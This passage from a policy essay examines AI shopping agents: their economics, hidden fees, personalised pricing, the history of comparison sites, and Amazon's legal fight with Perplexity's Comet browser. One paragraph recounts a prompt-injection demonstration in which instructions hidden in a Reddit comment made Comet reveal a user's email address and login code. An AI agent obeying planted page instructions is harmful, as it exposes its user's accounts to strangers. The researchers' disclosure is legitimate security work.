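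*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from transaction costs, which include learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs shape how firms are organised. The five authors, one of whom works for Amazon, expect people to use an AI agent if it chooses better than they would, or if it chooses about as well or slightly worse but saves them a lot of effort. They think agents will catch on first where people already hire human agents, as in housing, where a family that may buy once a decade deals with people who sell homes every day.

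Van Loo (2026) argues in *Consumer Agents* that US law gave workers and investors help from third parties but gave consumers nobody to act for them. Between 1934 and 1940, Congress protected unions and regulated stockbrokers and investment advisers, while consumers got only a law against unfair and deceptive sellers. Van Loo thinks policing sellers one practice at a time is too slow. The FTC's rule against drip pricing (revealing compulsory fees late in a purchase) came in 2024, at least fifteen years after good evidence of harm began to appear. Human agents could never have filled the gap, because about half of consumer transactions are for less than $25, but software can be worth using even to save a few dollars on groceries.

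Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* accepts most of this argument but raises more concern about whom the software serves. It distinguishes agents that "work for you" from agents that "work on you", and argues that the first kind should owe their users a duty of loyalty.

### Eight things an agent can do

| What the agent does | What the buyer was missing | Needed from the buyer | Needed from the seller |
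|---|---|---|---|
| Searches many sellers | Other offers | A description of what they want | Pages or data that software can read |
| Works out the all-in price | Compulsory fees | Dates, address, luggage and anything else that changes the fees | Access to every step before payment |
| Reads the contract | Terms | Which terms they would refuse | Full terms before purchase |
| Waits for a better time | How the price moves | A deadline and a maximum price | A price it can check repeatedly |
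| Asks for quotes anonymously | The price a stranger would pay | Permission to shop without their account | Prices that don't require a login |
| Pools prices seen by many users | What other people pay | Permission to share prices and some personal details | Nothing beyond the prices users already see |
| Negotiates | The lowest price the seller would accept | A limit and the authority to agree | A person or system that will bargain |
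| Cancels or switches | The time and attention to act | Account access and approval | A cancellation route that software can use |

Many of these functions depend on the seller cooperating with the agent, or at least not blocking it. They also depend on the agent being competent and loyal.

Buyers can gain a lot from a wider search. Van Loo cites an estimate that removing search costs from US car insurance would make each insured driver $1,138 a year better off. People also choose badly among a single company's offers. Mobile phone customers overpaid by 8% on average because they picked the wrong plan from their own carrier, so an agent could have helped them without comparing carriers.

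How well an agent searches depends on how well it knows what the user wants. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of things, including schools, the journey to work and the layout. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a model in which software with a slightly wrong picture of what a person wants searches an unlimited pool of partners for them. If enough traits matter, the person does better by meeting just two candidates. That model is about matching people, and far fewer traits matter in a motor insurance policy or a printer cartridge. Agents should therefore do best with standard products, which are also the easiest to compare on price.

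Waiting helps when a price changes over time but is the same for everyone. Suppose a suitcase is equally likely to cost anything from $100 to $200 each week. Someone who must buy now pays $150 on average. An agent that can wait one more week should buy now only if the price is below $150, and will pay about $138 on average. If it can wait up to three weeks, it will pay about $126. Real prices usually depend on the previous week's, so the saving could be larger or smaller. A service called AutoSlash did something similar for rental cars, rebooking customers when prices fell, until the leading rental companies blocked it from their customers' accounts.

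### A shopping assistant against hidden fees

A hotel room advertised at $120 with a $45 fee added at the end costs more than a $150 room with everything included, but a traveller who sorts by advertised price will probably see the $120 room first. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2021), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, studied this kind of pricing in a large field experiment on StubHub, a ticket resale site. When the site showed its fees from the start, people bought fewer and cheaper tickets. According to Van Loo, revealing the fees late raised spending by 21%.

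In *Measuring and Mitigating Drip Pricing Overcharge*, Lu, Markovits, Miller and Van Loo (2025) tested whether software could undo this. They built an online marketplace and gave 1,608 people $15 each to spend on real gift cards. The same card was on sale at different prices, and the researchers varied how the price appeared at the beginning and end of the purchase in 33 ways. They also gave a random subset of participants an automated assistant that pointed out and linked to a cheaper offer for the same card.

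Drip pricing raised the average price paid for the same cards by up to 13% compared with showing the whole price from the start. The effect levelled off at about 10% as the hidden part of the price grew. With the assistant, the share of purchases in which people overpaid fell by 63%. Van Loo, describing preliminary results, says the assistant cut the average overcharge by about half.

The assistant changed buyers' behaviour enough that a seller would have earned more by showing the full price at the start than by hiding part of it. People who met hidden fees trusted the marketplace less, even though outside sellers had set the fees, and the assistant somewhat increased this loss of trust. A marketplace may therefore not want such a tool, even if it earns nothing from the fees.

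This is good evidence that an accurate warning helps, because the researchers assigned the assistant at random and people spent real money. But gift cards are an easy case. One $10 card for a given shop is as good as another, so the assistant didn't have to judge quality, and it didn't have to find the fees itself. Some agents are bad at finding fees. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents that shop on simulated websites, one version of GPT-5.6 made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 attempts when a product's full price appeared late.

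More than a third of the overpayments also remained, even though the assistant had found a better deal and linked to it. An agent with authority to buy could have taken the cheaper card itself.

### Reading terms and acting on them

Few people read contracts. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, cite tracking data in which only 0.1% to 1% of shoppers opened a software licence. An agent can read every clause and look for the few that matter, such as an automatic renewal or a charge for leaving early. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* proposes agents that reject contracts whose privacy terms their users find objectionable, without trying to negotiate. This works only if another seller offers better terms or the user is willing to go without.

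Failing to act on contract terms may be a bigger problem for buyers than failing to read them. Huang and Xiao simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and the rental companies. The contract included an extra, selected by default, that renters could cancel online before a deadline. The simulated renters opened the small print on 82.5% of days, far more often than real people do, but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. When an assistant could cancel for them after they approved its plan, the rate rose to 97%.

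Advice alone raised it to 93%. That figure probably overstates how much advice would help people, since the gift card shoppers often passed up a cheaper card that was one click away. The case for letting an agent act, rather than just advise, is therefore likely stronger for real customers than for simulated ones. But sellers can more easily obstruct an agent that acts than one that advises. When the rental company accepted cancellations only by phone, assisted renters cancelled in time on 13% of rentals.

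George would gain more from this function than from any other. He could already find cheaper insurance on any comparison site, but only if he remembered to look. An agent could switch him to a cheaper policy whenever the saving passed an amount he had chosen.

### Choosing what to tell the seller

An agent can check the price both from the user's account and as a stranger, then take the lower one. The headphone shop charges strangers $50, but when signed in, Ada pays $70 and Ben pays $40. Ada therefore saves $20 by shopping as a stranger, while Ben does better signed in. This works less well as more people do it. If everyone like Ada shops as a stranger and everyone like Ben signs in, the shop can work out that strangers are people like Ada and charge them $70.

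*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) models a market in which buyers control what each seller learns about them. Buyers can withhold facts but can't fake them, and sellers draw conclusions from what buyers withhold.

In a simple example, a monopolist sells a product that costs nothing to make, and buyers' valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $120. If the seller knows nothing about individual buyers, it charges $60 and half of them buy. Per potential buyer, the seller's profit averages $30 and buyer surplus averages $15. If buyers can only reveal their exact valuation or stay silent, they gain nothing from controlling their data. A buyer who proves that the product is worth $40 to her will be charged $40 and have no surplus left.

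Buyers do better if they can prove that their valuation falls within a range. Suppose everyone with a valuation between $30 and $60 proves only that. The seller's best price for them is $30, because a higher price would lose more from missed sales than it would gain from the remaining buyers. People between $15 and $30 can do the same and pay $15, and so on for lower valuations. Those above $60 can't prove that they belong in a lower group, so they still pay $60. Everyone now buys, and no buyer pays more than before. Average surplus rises from $15 to $20, and profit rises from $30 to $40.

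When sellers compete, buyers can gain without proving ranges. In the earlier example of a mile-long street with a shop at each end, everyone pays $10 if prices are uniform, and $5 on average if both shops know where everyone lives. If customers choose what to reveal to each shop, the average falls to $3.75. Those who live within a quarter of a mile of a shop hide their location from it but reveal it to the far shop, which cuts its price to $0 to try to win them. The near shop can infer only that these customers live close by, so its best price for them is $5, since at a higher price it would lose too many to its rival. Customers nearer the middle of the street reveal their location to both shops and pay less than $5.

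Competition limits how much a seller can charge buyers who withhold information. A monopolist that suspects these buyers value the product highly can charge a high price and risk losing only those who value it less. If a seller with a rival does the same, it will also lose customers who value the product highly but can buy it elsewhere.

Few people would work out what to reveal to each shop, but an agent could do it for every purchase. The main difficulty is proof, because nobody can document what a pair of headphones is worth to them. Agents would have to rely on rough substitutes, such as student status or income. They would also have to know a great deal about their users. Ben-Shahar (2025), in *Can Consumers Roar Back?*, suggests that privacy protection might backfire by handicapping agents, which perform best when they know their users well. A law that kept people's data from their own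 agents would have this effect, but one that only restricted sellers would not, and it would leave agents with more to bargain with.

### Comparing prices across users

A shopper who sees eggs priced at $4.79 can't tell whether others see $3.99. Groundwork Collaborative had to recruit hundreds of volunteers for its Instacart tests to find out. An agent with many users could collect the same evidence from their ordinary shopping.

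It could also show whether prices depend on who the shopper is, which the volunteers' data left open. If shoppers were divided equally among the five prices at the Safeway in Washington, the standard deviation of the prices they paid would be about 30 cents. If poorer shoppers paid 10 cents more on average than richer ones, that gap could easily be due to chance in a sample of 20 from each group. With 500 from each group, it would be about five times the standard error, which is very strong evidence of a real difference.

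This function requires the least from sellers, because the agent only records what its users see anyway. It requires more from users, who must let the agent's maker store the prices they are shown alongside facts such as their income and age. Those records would themselves be valuable to a pricing company. The prices must also be recorded at nearly the same time, so the method will work better for popular groceries than for an unusual pair of shoes. Consumer Reports hopes that agents will look for such patterns across groups of consumers and then organise collective action.

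### Bargaining, alone or together

An agent can ask for a discount without embarrassment and can bargain with ten sellers at once. It may also get a better price because it can be told to refuse a price its user would accept. Suppose a buyer values a sofa at $1,000, and the shop would accept anything above $600. A buyer who loves the sofa may pay $950. An agent with orders to walk away above $700 will get it for $700 or less, if the shop believes the limit is real.

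The shop can give its own software similar orders. If that software won't go below $900, the two agents will fail to agree and the $400 gain from a sale will be lost. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a race to give tougher orders, which is easier with software than with people because owners can set their software's preferences almost as they like. They also cite experiments in which some AI agents got much better deals than others, so a gap in the quality of agents could replace the gap in information.

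A buyer can bargain with a pricing algorithm even without discussing the price. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat argues that when a seller bases prices on a person's past purchases, refusing an offer today can lead to a lower one later. In Porat's online experiment, an algorithm offered people a $10 gift card over several rounds, at prices that depended on their earlier decisions. An agent could keep refusing offers for longer than most people would, but its user would have to go without the product in the meantime.

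Agents could also combine, which Pigou thought ordinary consumers were hardly ever able to do. Gal and Elkin-Koren expect algorithms to form coalitions of buyers automatically to get better terms. Suppose 200 people want a washing machine this month and don't mind which of three similar models they get. A shop has little reason to give any one of them a discount, but it might accept a much lower margin to win all 200 sales. The coalition works only if its members will buy whichever model wins, which means giving up some choice. A large enough coalition could itself become a problem, and Ben-Shahar raises the possibility of consumer "cartels" that push prices below sellers' costs.

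### Agents available in 2026

Many current tools focus on the simpler functions. Van Loo describes Capital One Shopping, a browser tool that alerts people when an item is cheaper at another shop, including delivery. Credit Karma, a personal finance service, lists credit cards with their interest rates, annual fees and the credit score an applicant needs. ChatGPT has a service called Shopping Research. Perplexity, an AI search company, goes further with a tool that shops for the user. Amazon has blocked both the ChatGPT and Perplexity tools from its site.

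Agents that operate a web browser can in principle carry out several more of the functions in the table. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled as a person would, so it could use sites that have no interface for software. Huang and Xiao note that at least one agent already in use asks the user before every purchase.

By July 2026, AI companies, payment networks and large retailers were offering shopping research tools and agent modes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*. The assistants from retailers such as Walmart, Amazon and Target are platform agents. According to LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi and colleagues compare such assistants to a bowling alley's rental shoes, which are convenient but chosen by the alley. Payment is also getting easier. In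 April, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on secure logins, announced that it would work with Google and Mastercard to develop standards for purchases by agents.

These products mainly make it easier to find and pay for things, which can save time without saving money. In an experiment reported by ProMarket, people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. A tool that pools its users' prices to catch personalised pricing would do more to offset firms' data advantage, but a company that earns money from sellers has little reason to build one.

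### What stays hidden

A seller has to show its offer, fees and terms before it can make a sale, so an agent with access can collect them. But the seller never has to reveal any customer profile it used to set the price. Ada's agent can discover that the seller charges her $70 when she is signed in and $50 when she is signed out, but not whether the difference comes from her past purchases, her postcode or a random test.

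Privacy law helps a little. Van Loo writes that California requires businesses to give people their data in a form that software can read, and that eighteen other states have since granted similar rights. An agent could request these records from every shop its user visits and correct the mistakes. But a list of what Ada bought and clicked on doesn't explain how a model turns it into $70, and the model may also use data from thousands of other customers. The same limits apply to an insurer's or lender's risk score.

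Some of what sellers know isn't recorded. An agent can check a used car's mileage against its service records and compare the price with a thousand similar cars, but the owner also knows how well it starts on a cold morning. Better records reduce Akerlof's problem, but buyers still need a guarantee or an inspection to cover what the records leave out.

The shop's hidden profile of Ada matters most when no other shop sells the headphones, because her agent can't find a better offer elsewhere. The agent can still wait, withhold her data or try to prove that she belongs in a group that is charged less, but it would have to do so without knowing what the shop has already inferred about her.

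## Why independent buyer's agents have been scarce

Software that shops for the buyer is almost as old as online shopping. In 1995 Andersen Consulting developed BargainFinder, which took the name of a CD and its artist and fetched the CD's price from several online music shops. Most of those shops quickly blocked it, according to *The Impact of Shopbots on Electronic Markets* (Smith, 2002), and *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices* (Crowston and MacInnes) later described it as defunct. But many shops seem to have cooperated with uVision, an agent for computer products, perhaps because each expected to be cheapest for something.

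Jango, made by Netbot, searched shops selling music, books and computers. Excite, a search site, bought Netbot in October 1997 and moved Jango from shoppers' computers to the shopping pages of Excite's website. Jango's users then depended on a company that earned its money from advertisers.

Comparison sites such as MySimon and Dealtime followed. At first they usually listed offers by price and earned money from banner advertisements and commissions, typically 3% to 5% of each sale they referred. In late 2000 and early 2001, most of them began to let retailers pay for a higher place on the list. MySimon's president had already said it was "hardly a recipe for success if your bot focuses only on price". Placement fees soon made up 40% of a typical site's revenue, banner advertisements 50% and commissions 10%, so none came from shoppers. CNET, a technology news site, paid $700 million for MySimon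 in 2000.

These sites did help some buyers. Smith cites a study which found that term life insurance prices fell by 8% to 15% between 1995 and 1997 as comparison sites spread. The price of whole life policies, which the sites didn't cover, did not fall. But shoppers on the comparison site Dealtime most often waited 45 seconds for results, and a typical search returned offers from 28 shops. Smith reports that, under reasonable assumptions about how much people dislike waiting and reading long lists, 90% of these shoppers would have done better to go straight to their favourite shop.

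### Millions of sales against thirty purchases

Suppose a retailer with 20 million sales a year spends $5 million a year on a pricing model that adds an average of $1 to the profit on each sale. The model costs 25 cents a sale, and the retailer comes out $15 million ahead each year.

Suppose that a buyer's agent also costs $5 million a year, and saves each user $3 on each of 30 purchases a year. No single buyer would spend $5 million to save $90. A million buyers would save $90 million between them, easily enough to cover the cost. But somebody has to bring them together, whereas the retailer's managers can decide to spend the money themselves. If the agent's maker charges $20 a year, it needs 250,000 subscribers to break even. It must persuade them to pay before they have saved anything, and cover its losses until enough of them subscribe.

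The retailer also starts with far more data. It sees all 20 million sales and the visitors who left without buying, and it can vary its prices to learn more, as ZipRecruiter did with thousands of employers in about a month. A household sees its own 30 purchases, each at one price. An agent could pool the records of many households, but a new agent has no users' records to pool, so it has less to offer its first users.

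### Free advice and who pays for it

People rarely pay for shopping advice, partly because they can't tell what it is worth until they have taken it. Comparison sites therefore charge the sellers. If every seller pays the same rate, a site gains little by steering buyers to a more expensive shop. Suppose a site that earns a 4% commission finds the same laptop for $1,000 at one shop and $950 at another. The buyer saves $50 by choosing the cheaper shop, while the site earns $38 instead of $40, so it has little reason to risk its reputation by recommending the more expensive one.

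A comparison site has a much stronger incentive to steer shoppers to expensive sellers when sellers pay different commission rates. If the expensive shop pays 5% and the cheap one pays nothing, the site earns $50 from a $1,000 sale at the expensive shop and nothing from a sale at the cheap one. It can leave out the cheap shop without misleading anyone about the price. In the 1990s, the comparison service Wireless Dimension did not send shoppers to the phone company Bell Atlantic Mobile's online store, because the two firms had no referral deal.

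A comparison site can also lose its value to shoppers if too many retailers join. Smith describes a model in which the site earns most when every shopper uses it but some retailers stay off it. If all retailers joined, competition would remove the price differences, and shoppers would no longer have a reason to visit. An agent that charged its users would have a similar problem. If it made enough shops cut their prices for everybody, people could get the lower prices without subscribing.

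### What sellers did to Pricewatch

Sellers can also make their offers harder to compare. The best-documented case comes from Pricewatch, a site that listed computer parts by price, cheapest first. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, recorded the lowest 12 or 24 prices for four kinds of memory module every hour from May 2000 to May 2001. A retailer with two websites gave them its sales and wholesale costs. Both websites sold each kind of module in low, medium and high quality, and relied on the low-quality version to rank well on Pricewatch.

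Customers for the low-quality modules were very sensitive to price. One kind cost about $67 on average, and Ellison and Ellison estimate that raising its price by 67 cents would have cut its sales by more than a fifth. Dropping from first to seventh place on the list cut its sales by 83%. A standard formula implies that a seller facing such customers could charge only 3% to 6% more than its costs, but the retailer's average markup was about 12%.

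Retailers protected their margins by adding costs and complications that the list didn't show. Pricewatch at first ranked offers without shipping, so some sellers listed a module at $1 and added $40 for "shipping and handling" at checkout. Pricewatch then capped the charge for standard delivery at $11. One company responded by warning that orders with standard delivery might take two weeks. Later Pricewatch made retailers report shipping charges and ranked offers by the total. Other sellers offered no warranty on the cheap module and charged 20% for returns, or hid the advertised price so well that the researchers never found it. One website added several upgrades to the order by default, and customers had to untick them.

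Shops offered the cheap module mainly to attract customers they could sell something better. When a website dropped from first to seventh place on the list of cheap modules, its sales of medium-quality modules fell by 66% and its sales of high-quality ones by 51%. Many shoppers evidently used Pricewatch to find the cheapest shops, then looked for a better module at only a few of them. A search engine could find them the cheapest module, but they couldn't ask it for a decent one with reasonable delivery and a warranty.

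Selling upgrades also made retailers less keen to undercut each other. Low-quality modules made up 63% of one website's sales of larger modules when it was first on the list, but only 35% when it was tenth. A price cut that takes a shop to the top of the list is therefore less profitable, because it brings in mostly people who won't pay for the better product.

This evidence comes from a single retailer in an unusual market, where many customers knew a lot about computers. A 12% markup is also thin, so Pricewatch's users probably still got good prices. But the retailers kept perhaps two to four times the margin we would expect given how sensitive demand for the cheap modules was to price, even though the site's owner was trying to stop them.

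Software that collected prices from web pages could be easier to fool. In 2001 Ellison and Ellison searched for a memory module on Yahoo's shopping site. The five lowest prices came from merchants who had got Yahoo's software to read their prices as zero. Anyone who clicked through could see the real prices, which were 50% to 100% higher than those on Pricewatch.

### What AI has changed

In the 1990s, programmers usually had to write separate code for each shop an agent visited. Researchers at the University of Washington tried to avoid this with a program that learned how each shop described its products. A language model can read pages written for people, including returns policies, so an agent no longer needs custom code for every shop. A shopper can also now ask for a decent memory module with reasonable delivery and a warranty. That removes one of the Pricewatch retailers' advantages,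 but the $40 fee that appears only at checkout remains a problem unless the agent can get that far and notices it.

An agent is also cheaper to build, because its maker can rent a general-purpose model from an AI company. If this cuts the fixed cost in the earlier example from $5 million a year to $500,000, an agent with a $20 fee would need 25,000 subscribers instead of 250,000. But the maker must also pay for computing every time the agent shops. If this costs 50 cents a purchase, 30 purchases would cost $15, leaving $5 from each subscriber to cover the fixed cost, so the agent would need 100,000 subscribers. Better models have made it much easier to start an agent, but harder to run a free one at a loss, because every extra user costs money.

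AI has done little to change who holds the data. Retailers have much larger sales records than buyer's agents do and can study them with the same models. A new agent still starts with no sales data.

Trust is a harder problem for a program that buys than for a website that lists prices. Consumer Reports points out that such an agent needs very personal details about its user, and that businesses are unsure how to deal with agents because of the risks to privacy, security and their own reputations. Payment has become safer. In November 2026, OpenAI released a payment service that lets its agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026)). The service does not protect a user whose agent picks a bad product and asks for approval to buy it.

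A new company also has to compete with names people know. In nearly 40,000 searches for books on Dealtime in 1999, only 49% of customers chose the lowest price, and Amazon could charge $1.72 more than a little-known shop before it lost its advantage. Shoppers who would pay extra to buy a book from a familiar company may well be at least as cautious about whom they let spend their money.

### Shops' own assistants

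A retailer that builds an assistant avoids nearly all these difficulties. It already has the customers, their purchase records and often their card details. It can spread the cost over its existing sales, and it won't block its own software. Platform agents have therefore spread much faster than independent ones. Walmart brought its assistant, Sparky, to Canada in the autumn of 2026, as other retailers there were expanding their own AI tools (Rivett, 2026, *Walmart Brings Sparky AI Shopping Assistant to Canada*). According to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026), Amazon also wants customers to use its own assistant and blocks outside agents such as Meta's Muse, while Walmart admits outside agents that follow its rules.

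In February 2026 Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, told investors that Sparky users spent about 35% more per order, on average, than non-users. About half of Walmart's app users had tried it (Axios' *Walmart extends growth streak under new CEO*, 2026). Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, call the difference in order size a "35% premium" and expect it to grow as agents collect more data.

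The comparison doesn't show that Sparky made anyone spend more, because people may be more likely to use an assistant when they have a lot to buy. Suppose a weekly shop costs $150 and a quick trip for milk and bread costs $50, with or without Sparky. If weekly shops make up 58% of Sparky users' orders and 30% of everyone else's, the average order is $108 for Sparky users and $80 for everyone else, a gap of 35%.

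By November, Walmart was reporting that Sparky users' baskets were 40% larger (Best, 2026, *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*). "Drives" is a stronger word than the figures support. Use of Sparky in the US had more than doubled in a year, according to the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇's *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026). If the original gap existed only because unusually big spenders tried Sparky first, it would probably have shrunk as more ordinary customers joined. It didn't, which is slight evidence that Sparky increases spending, but Walmart had also had nine months to change Sparky, and the newer users may have spent more for other reasons. Walmart could settle the question by offering Sparky to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves.

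Even a real increase in basket size may not be bad for customers. Someone who finds everything at Walmart may skip a trip to another shop, and the figures don't measure whether users paid more for the same items. But Walmart uses these figures to judge Sparky in front of investors, and an independent agent that did its job well would often make the basket cheaper.

### How AI companies earn money from shopping

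In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout for purchases in ChatGPT, but by March it had shifted to a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products (Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026). It has also built tools for sellers, including agents that answer customers' questions on a company's behalf, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

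Advertising has grown much faster. ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in February 2026, and the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In September OpenAI opened the service to Amazon's advertisers (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*), although Amazon blocks ChatGPT's shopping tool from its site. AiSeek's *OpenAI adds 26 markets to ChatGPT advertising rollout* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after the launch.

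ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so $1 billion a year is only about 80 cents from each. In the earlier example, an agent saved its user $90 a year. If real agents save people even a tenth of that, users could pay many times what advertisers do. They don't, because collecting 80 cents from each of a billion people would be expensive, while an advertiser pays one large bill.

OpenAI takes no cut of purchases made through its new Wallet "to start", according to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026). If OpenAI later charged shops a fee, it would have the same incentives as the old comparison sites, but with an agent that can also complete the purchase.

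Google earns most of its money from advertising, and is extending that business to AI shopping. In January 2026 it introduced a standard that lets agents connect to a retailer's systems and fetch live prices, including loyalty discounts. It is also testing Direct Offers, which let retailers give discounts to people shopping with its AI. Google says it forbids retailers from showing a higher price on Google than on their own sites (Swant 2026, *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws*). It did not explain what data determine who gets an offer, so some of these discounts may be personalised prices. Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer and a critic of Google's record on labelling advertisements, thinks the new tools are not very different from ordinary search advertising.

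None of these companies makes an independent agent as defined here, because they all take money from sellers. The Wallet comes closest to an agent that its users pay for, since OpenAI released it first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. Nearly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or about one in twelve of its weekly users. These subscribers give OpenAI a reason to please buyers, but their subscriptions cover much more than shopping, and few would notice if an agent missed a slightly cheaper pair of headphones.

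Consumer Reports, a non-profit that would be well suited to run an independent agent, has called for start-ups, businesses and public-interest groups to invest in agents that work for consumers. But no shopping agent funded only by user fees or a non-profit appears to have reached an audience close in size to Sparky's or ChatGPT's.

An independent agent may have the best chance with large, infrequent bills, where a user can see the saving and might pay a share of it. If an agent cut George's motor insurance from £500 to £420 and its maker took 20% of the saving, the maker would earn £16. George and the maker would first have to agree on what he would otherwise have paid, and the maker would gain from setting that figure too high. The maker would also earn nothing in a year when the agent searched the whole market and found that George already had the best price.

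## Whether sellers can keep buyers' agents out

An independent agent that could pay for itself would still need sellers to give it access. If George's agent can't get quotes from the largest insurers, it can't tell him whether £420 is a good price, and he has less reason to use it. A seller can block the software, forbid it in the terms that customers accept, or sue its maker. The seller can also open its own channel for agents and set the conditions for using it.

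### How a website recognises an agent

The mildest method is a file called robots.txt, in which a website lists the programs it doesn't want. In August 2025 Amazon used one to ask software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Programs can ignore the request, and the file identifies them only by the name they give in a line of text called the user-agent string, where their makers can write anything. Amazon could not use robots.txt against Meta's new agent, Muse, because there was no name to list, as Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

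Websites can also look for signs that are harder to fake, such as requests from a data centre or clicks faster than a person could make. These signs help more against some agents than others. Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, runs on the customer's computer. It connects from the customer's home with the customer's login, so a shop has much more trouble telling the agent from the customer.

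Blocks can also hurt buyers. One user had Muse compile a daily list of watches for sale on eBay, with prices, shipping charges and notes on condition, until eBay blocked it. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that when The Verge tried similar searches in November, Muse sometimes sent people to other sites that mirrored eBay's listings. eBay's user agreement already banned "buy-for-me agents" that order without human review, but this agent was only reading listings. eBay says it has no blanket ban and has not explained why Muse lost access.

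### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

eBay had fought a similar battle a quarter of a century earlier. A company called Bidder's Edge copied listings from more than a hundred auction sites so that buyers could search them all at once. eBay blocked 169 of the internet addresses it used, and Bidder's Edge carried on through proxy servers, which hid where its requests came from. In May 2000 a federal judge in California, Ronald Whyte, ordered it to stop sending automated queries to eBay without permission.

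Judge Whyte relied on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property, here eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day, which was at most 1.53% of eBay's traffic and did little harm by itself. But Whyte reasoned that if Bidder's Edge could do this, others would follow, and together they might slow or crash eBay's site.

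*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* is of limited use to sellers against a modern shopping agent. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that trespass to chattels, the claim eBay had relied on, requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system, and an agent that opens thirty pages to buy one pair of headphones does no such harm. eBay had also been willing to discuss a licence under which Bidder's Edge would search only when one of its users asked, which is roughly how an agent like Comet works.

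### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet looks and works much like Google's Chrome browser, but users can ask its Assistant to do tasks such as finding and buying an item on Amazon. Comet opens Amazon's pages on the user's computer in the usual way. The Assistant takes screenshots of the pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back instructions. The Assistant then carries these out in the browser, which is the only part of the system that exchanges data with Amazon.

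Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents could not use its store. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. It alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string. On October 31, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of "persistently" refusing to operate transparently (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November.

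Amazon's complaint centred on undisclosed automation. Its terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). Comet went into customers' accounts and identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon said it "covertly poses as a human customer" (quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork). Perplexity built Comet on the same open-source code as Chrome, and some other browsers built on that code also identify themselves as Chrome, but they don't shop unsupervised. If a shop can't recognise an agent, it can't investigate a run of strange orders or limit what the agent may see.

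Amazon also has a reasonable argument about security. An agent in a customer's account can see past orders and delivery addresses, and a stranger may be able to trick it. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser to Comet, hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When they asked Comet to summarise the page, it followed the instructions and gave away the user's email address and a one-time login code.

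Amazon also objects that agents can worsen the customer's experience. It told the court that Comet might not choose the best price, product or delivery method. It has since complained that agents bypass the recommendations it bases on a customer's history (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). When an agent orders the wrong product, the customer will still return it to Amazon.

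Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some merit, because some apps did list restaurants without asking, and California banned the practice from 2021. But in January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had itself listed their products without their consent, through its Buy For Me feature, which buys from other shops' websites.

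Perplexity replied that Comet belongs to the customer, keeps login details on the customer's device and never on Perplexity's servers, and buys what the customer asks for. "Easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers," the company wrote in a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Perplexity believes Amazon objects because it would rather show people advertisements and sponsored results. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*, so it has a large financial reason to keep people looking at its pages, though its security concerns may still be valid.

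### The ruling of August 4, 2026

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1984 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney, who had earlier called the decision close, granted a preliminary injunction that would have barred Comet's agent from using customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered the accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The order never took effect, because she delayed it for a week and the appeals court then put it on hold (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

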